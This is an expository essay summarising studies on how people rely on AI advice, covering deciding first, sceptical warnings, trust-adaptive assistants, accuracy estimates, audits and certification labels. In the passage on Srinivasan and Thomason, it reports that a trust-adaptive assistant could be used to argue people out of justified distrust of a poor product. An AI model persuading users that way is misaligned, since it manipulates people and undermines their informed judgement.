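All the errors ran in the same direction, so people might respond differently to an algorithm that overrates a weak applicant. Hunsicker and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations did help people detect errors. The kind of explanation probably matters. An analyst can check a sentence quoted from the contract, but a merely plausible reason may persuade her without helping her tell whether the label is right.

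### Deciding first, and being told to doubt

Another remedy is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's advice. Comparing the two should make it harder for them to accept a wrong answer without thinking.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested this with 300 people who imagined working in a university's student support office. Participants looked at the grades and backgrounds of 15 second-year students and predicted which would drop out. A simulated AI system also made a prediction for each student and was right about 11 of the 15. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, while the other half made their own first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Within each half, some also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction.

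In this task, deciding first increased over-reliance. It had no direct effect on how much people said they trusted the system, but explanations raised trust only among those who had decided first. A company that tests explanations in one workflow therefore can't assume they will have the same effect in another.

Earlier studies had been more encouraging. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who decided first relied less on wrong advice than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation. But the people who decided first saw no explanations, and if explanations make wrong advice more convincing, leaving them out could have produced some of the benefit. Spillner and colleagues varied the workflow and the explanations separately, so their experiment is a better test of whether deciding first helps.

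The evidence for this result is still limited. All participants saw the same 15 students, and the system was wrong about only four of them, so the increase in over-reliance could depend on something unusual about those four. Participants also received no feedback, so those who made their own predictions first could compare them with the system's but not with the correct answers.

Breaking a task into smaller steps has had mixed results too. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that divides fact-checking into several steps and found no significant effect on trust in the AI system. It concludes that the workflow's success depends on how well people judge the AI's work at the intermediate steps. People who find that hard may gain little from the extra steps.

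An easier option is to tell people to be sceptical, as chatbots do with notices that they can make mistakes. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, some participants read at the start that some of the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was useful for spotting the others, and that they should stay cautious. The rest read more neutral instructions. Both groups did better with AI advice than without it, but the group told to be sceptical gained slightly less (0.85 on the d′ scale of discrimination, compared with 0.89).

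The difference is small, and another of their measures shows almost none. The two groups followed the advice about equally often when it contradicted the answers they had given in an earlier session without AI.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Told to stay sceptical | 74.4% | 34.3% |
| Neutral instructions | 74.0% | 34.8% |

The sceptical instruction helped in only one of the experiment's four versions, though it does not seem to have done serious harm. Peters and Scharlau gave it only once, before people started, and they cite a study by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. A constant reminder may work better than a single warning. But over-reliance could also fall because people follow less advice of every kind, so a firm that adds a disclaimer should also measure how much correct advice its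 staff reject.

### An assistant that adapts to the user's trust

People who trust a system too much get the same warning as people who trust it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason tried varying the help according to how much each person trusted the assistant at that moment.

Besides the science questions, the study included a task in which doctors chose between four possible diagnoses for invented patients. Each person worked through 30 problems. On each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

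These ratings were closely related to what people did next. Across trust levels, the correlation between trust and the switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95, far above the average of 0.15 in Patton's review. One reason is that Srinivasan and Thomason averaged many decisions at each trust level before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the noise in individual choices. They also asked a narrow question shortly before each choice, as Biswas and colleagues did. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

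The adaptive assistant behaved normally while trust was between 5 and 8. When trust fell below 5, it added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons its answer might be wrong. Each group in the main experiments had either 30 people answering science questions or 20 doctors.

When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. The counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Showing either kind all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. This may be because people stop reading explanations carefully when they always appear.

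Explanations were not always necessary. Making people wait ten seconds before they gave a final answer also reduced errors when their trust was high. Showing them a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when their trust was low.

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated assistant with a real language model, a small one that is much less capable than today's best models. The table covers only moments when trust was below 5 or above 8.

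| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is better evidence than a change in over-reliance or under-reliance alone. Across all these moments, the share of right advice people rejected plus the share of wrong advice they accepted was 83.5% with the ordinary assistant and 68.2% with the adaptive one. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice therefore widened from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. Each group had only 30 people, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

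The way the model produced its counter-arguments may have contributed. It worked through each question ten times and gave the most common answer. It could offer a counter-argument only if at least one of the ten attempts had reached the other answer. A counter-argument therefore meant that the model was less certain, which is when people should be more careful. The displayed confidence contained the same information, but people may have paid more attention to an argument than to a percentage.

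Such an assistant would be hard to use at work because it requires an estimate of the user's trust, and few people would want to rate their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from earlier interactions, including how often the AI had recently been right. The best one had a correlation of about 0.5 with people's own ratings, and none was good at detecting when trust was very high or very low.

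The second obstacle is that low trust is sometimes correct. The doctors chose the right diagnosis 74% of the time on their own, and the assistant about 71%. A doctor who relied mostly on her own judgement was not making an obvious mistake, yet the assistant would have responded to her doubts by arguing for its answer. A company could use the same method to talk people out of justified distrust of a poor product. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using the method to manipulate people and suggest that future systems could compare trust with the system's real accuracy before deciding whether to step in.

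### Comparing the person with the system

The comparison account suggests a more direct remedy: telling people how likely they are to be right and how likely the system is. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated both likelihoods for each decision and tried three ways of using them. One displayed the estimates, another used them to adapt the workflow, and the third used them to adapt the AI's recommendation. Taken together, these methods led people to accept wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, and the decisions people and AI made together improved.

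This is the result a firm should look for, since it means people got better at choosing between their own answer and the system's. It fits the earlier finding that hiring managers delegated more after they learned about their own errors. General warnings about AI can't have this effect because they contain no information about the person reading them. A lawyer who is right 95% of the time and a trainee who is right 70% of the time would get the same warning, although only the trainee should usually defer to a system that is right 80% of the time.

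Such estimates have their own risks. One participant who saw them felt "very confident" about decisions on which everyone agreed. That confidence is usually reasonable, but when the trainee and the system agree on a label, the label is still wrong in about one case in ten. The method also needs enough marked answers from each person to estimate how good they are at different kinds of case, and a new employee would have none.

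The estimates should be separate for each task, because people carry over part of their belief about a system from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues' assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on pictures. Someone who is right 70% of the time on all three and sees only the assistant's average accuracy of 60% should do everything herself. If she sees its accuracy on each task, she can hand over the pictures, which raises her overall accuracy from 70% to about 77%.

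A record also has to be long enough to change her mind. If she starts out believing the system is right 70% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten observations, then by the Beta-Binomial rule nine right answers in ten should raise her estimate to 80%, and 90 in 100 should raise it to 88%. A company that has tested its system on thousands of cases could therefore tell a new user more in one line than she would learn in months of use, provided her cases resemble the ones it tested.

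People can also learn about a system by correcting its mistakes, but this may distort their view of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review a system that found objects in photographs. Some only marked whether it was right, while others also corrected the boxes it had drawn around the objects. Those who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, although its accuracy was the same. This happened whether or not they believed the system was learning from their corrections.

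In two further experiments, people adjusted the list of words that a system had used to identify the topic of a text. Such choices are partly a matter of opinion, and correcting the system no longer lowered trust. Participants thought this system was improving over time, while those in the photograph experiment thought theirs was getting worse, though neither system had changed. Fixing errors seems to make them more memorable without making people better at counting them, so a firm should tell its staff the actual number of errors.

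### Errors that people never learn about

Track records, comparisons with the user and the adaptive assistant all work only if someone knows which answers were right. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that most real settings lack the immediate feedback their participants received. This is the strongest reason to doubt that people can match their trust to a system's reliability, because no change to the interface can make up for errors that nobody has found. The analyst who counted every summary as a success unless something went visibly wrong came to believe the system was 90% accurate, when it was right only 75% of the time.

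An audit can find some of these mistakes without the analyst having to catch them herself or wait for a dispute to reveal them. Suppose independent lawyers compare 100 of the summaries with their contracts and find that 25 leave out something important. If the analyst adds those 100 cases to the 30 she based her belief on, her estimate falls from 90% to about 78%, which is close to the truth.

Most people won't read an audit report, so auditors may have to summarise their findings in a certificate or label. Scharowski's 2024 dissertation, also called *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a label could show ordinary users that qualified auditors have examined a system and found it trustworthy. People seem to care who made a system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations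 had little effect on the residents. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it.

Experiments on labels have had less encouraging results. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing part of an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser and was told nothing more about it. A second group read that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser's processes as unbiased. A third read that the automated adviser had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that it would take their investment preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

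Formal verification can give much stronger assurance than ordinary testing because a proof covers every possible input, while a tester tries a limited number of cases. A proof could show, for example, that an adviser will never recommend a risky portfolio to someone who wants to avoid risk. Tausch and colleagues found that neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on trust, although they had expected people to trust the verified adviser most and the one without information least. The main change was in how well people felt they understood the adviser.

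Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and this had a much larger effect on their trust. A single result is poor evidence about an adviser. Suppose good advisers make money in 60% of years and bad ones in 50%. Someone who thinks her adviser is equally likely to be good or bad should be only about 55% sure that it is good after one profitable year. Participants seem to have given very little weight to a proof and a lot to a result that could easily have been luck.

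Their indifference to the proof was somewhat reasonable, though. The proof guaranteed that the adviser would respect their preferences, but not that it would make money, so people who cared mostly about returns learned little that mattered to them. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust depends on which contract a system is supposed to keep. The usefulness of a certificate also depends on which contract it covers.

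The wording of a label can also affect how people see an AI system, regardless of how well it performs. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then judged three situations. Compared with "reliable", the word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of the situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use. It also made people more inclined to see goodwill in the technology, which doesn't help them judge when to take over the driving.

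Other studies disagree about whether labels raise trust. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found no effect from AI certification labels, and research on online shops that found seals of approval increased trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) suggests that labels may work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect on systems that people already see as very good or very bad.

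To find out whether labels improve reliance, studies need to measure whether people rely more on good systems that have a label and less on bad systems that lack one, rather than whether labels raise trust. Neither Tausch and colleagues nor Dorsch and Deroy could test this, because their participants read about imaginary systems instead of working with real ones.

Researchers could test whether an honest auditor's label brings trust into line with reliability by having people classify contract clauses with one of two AI systems, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In one group, only the better system would carry the label. The other group would see no labels, and nobody in either group would learn which clauses their system got wrong. If the label works, the first group should follow the better system more, and the worse system less, than the second group does. People will follow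 the worse system less only if they know that a good system would have had a label.

Even a label that passed this test would help people choose a system more than it would help them judge a particular answer. The analyst who learns that a quarter of the summaries leave something out still doesn't know whether today's summary is one of them. If a more detailed audit showed that 20 of the 25 faulty summaries had missed a definition in an annex, she could read the annexes herself and rely on the summary for the rest. She would also need to know which version of the system the auditors tested, because an update could change how many mistakes occur and where.
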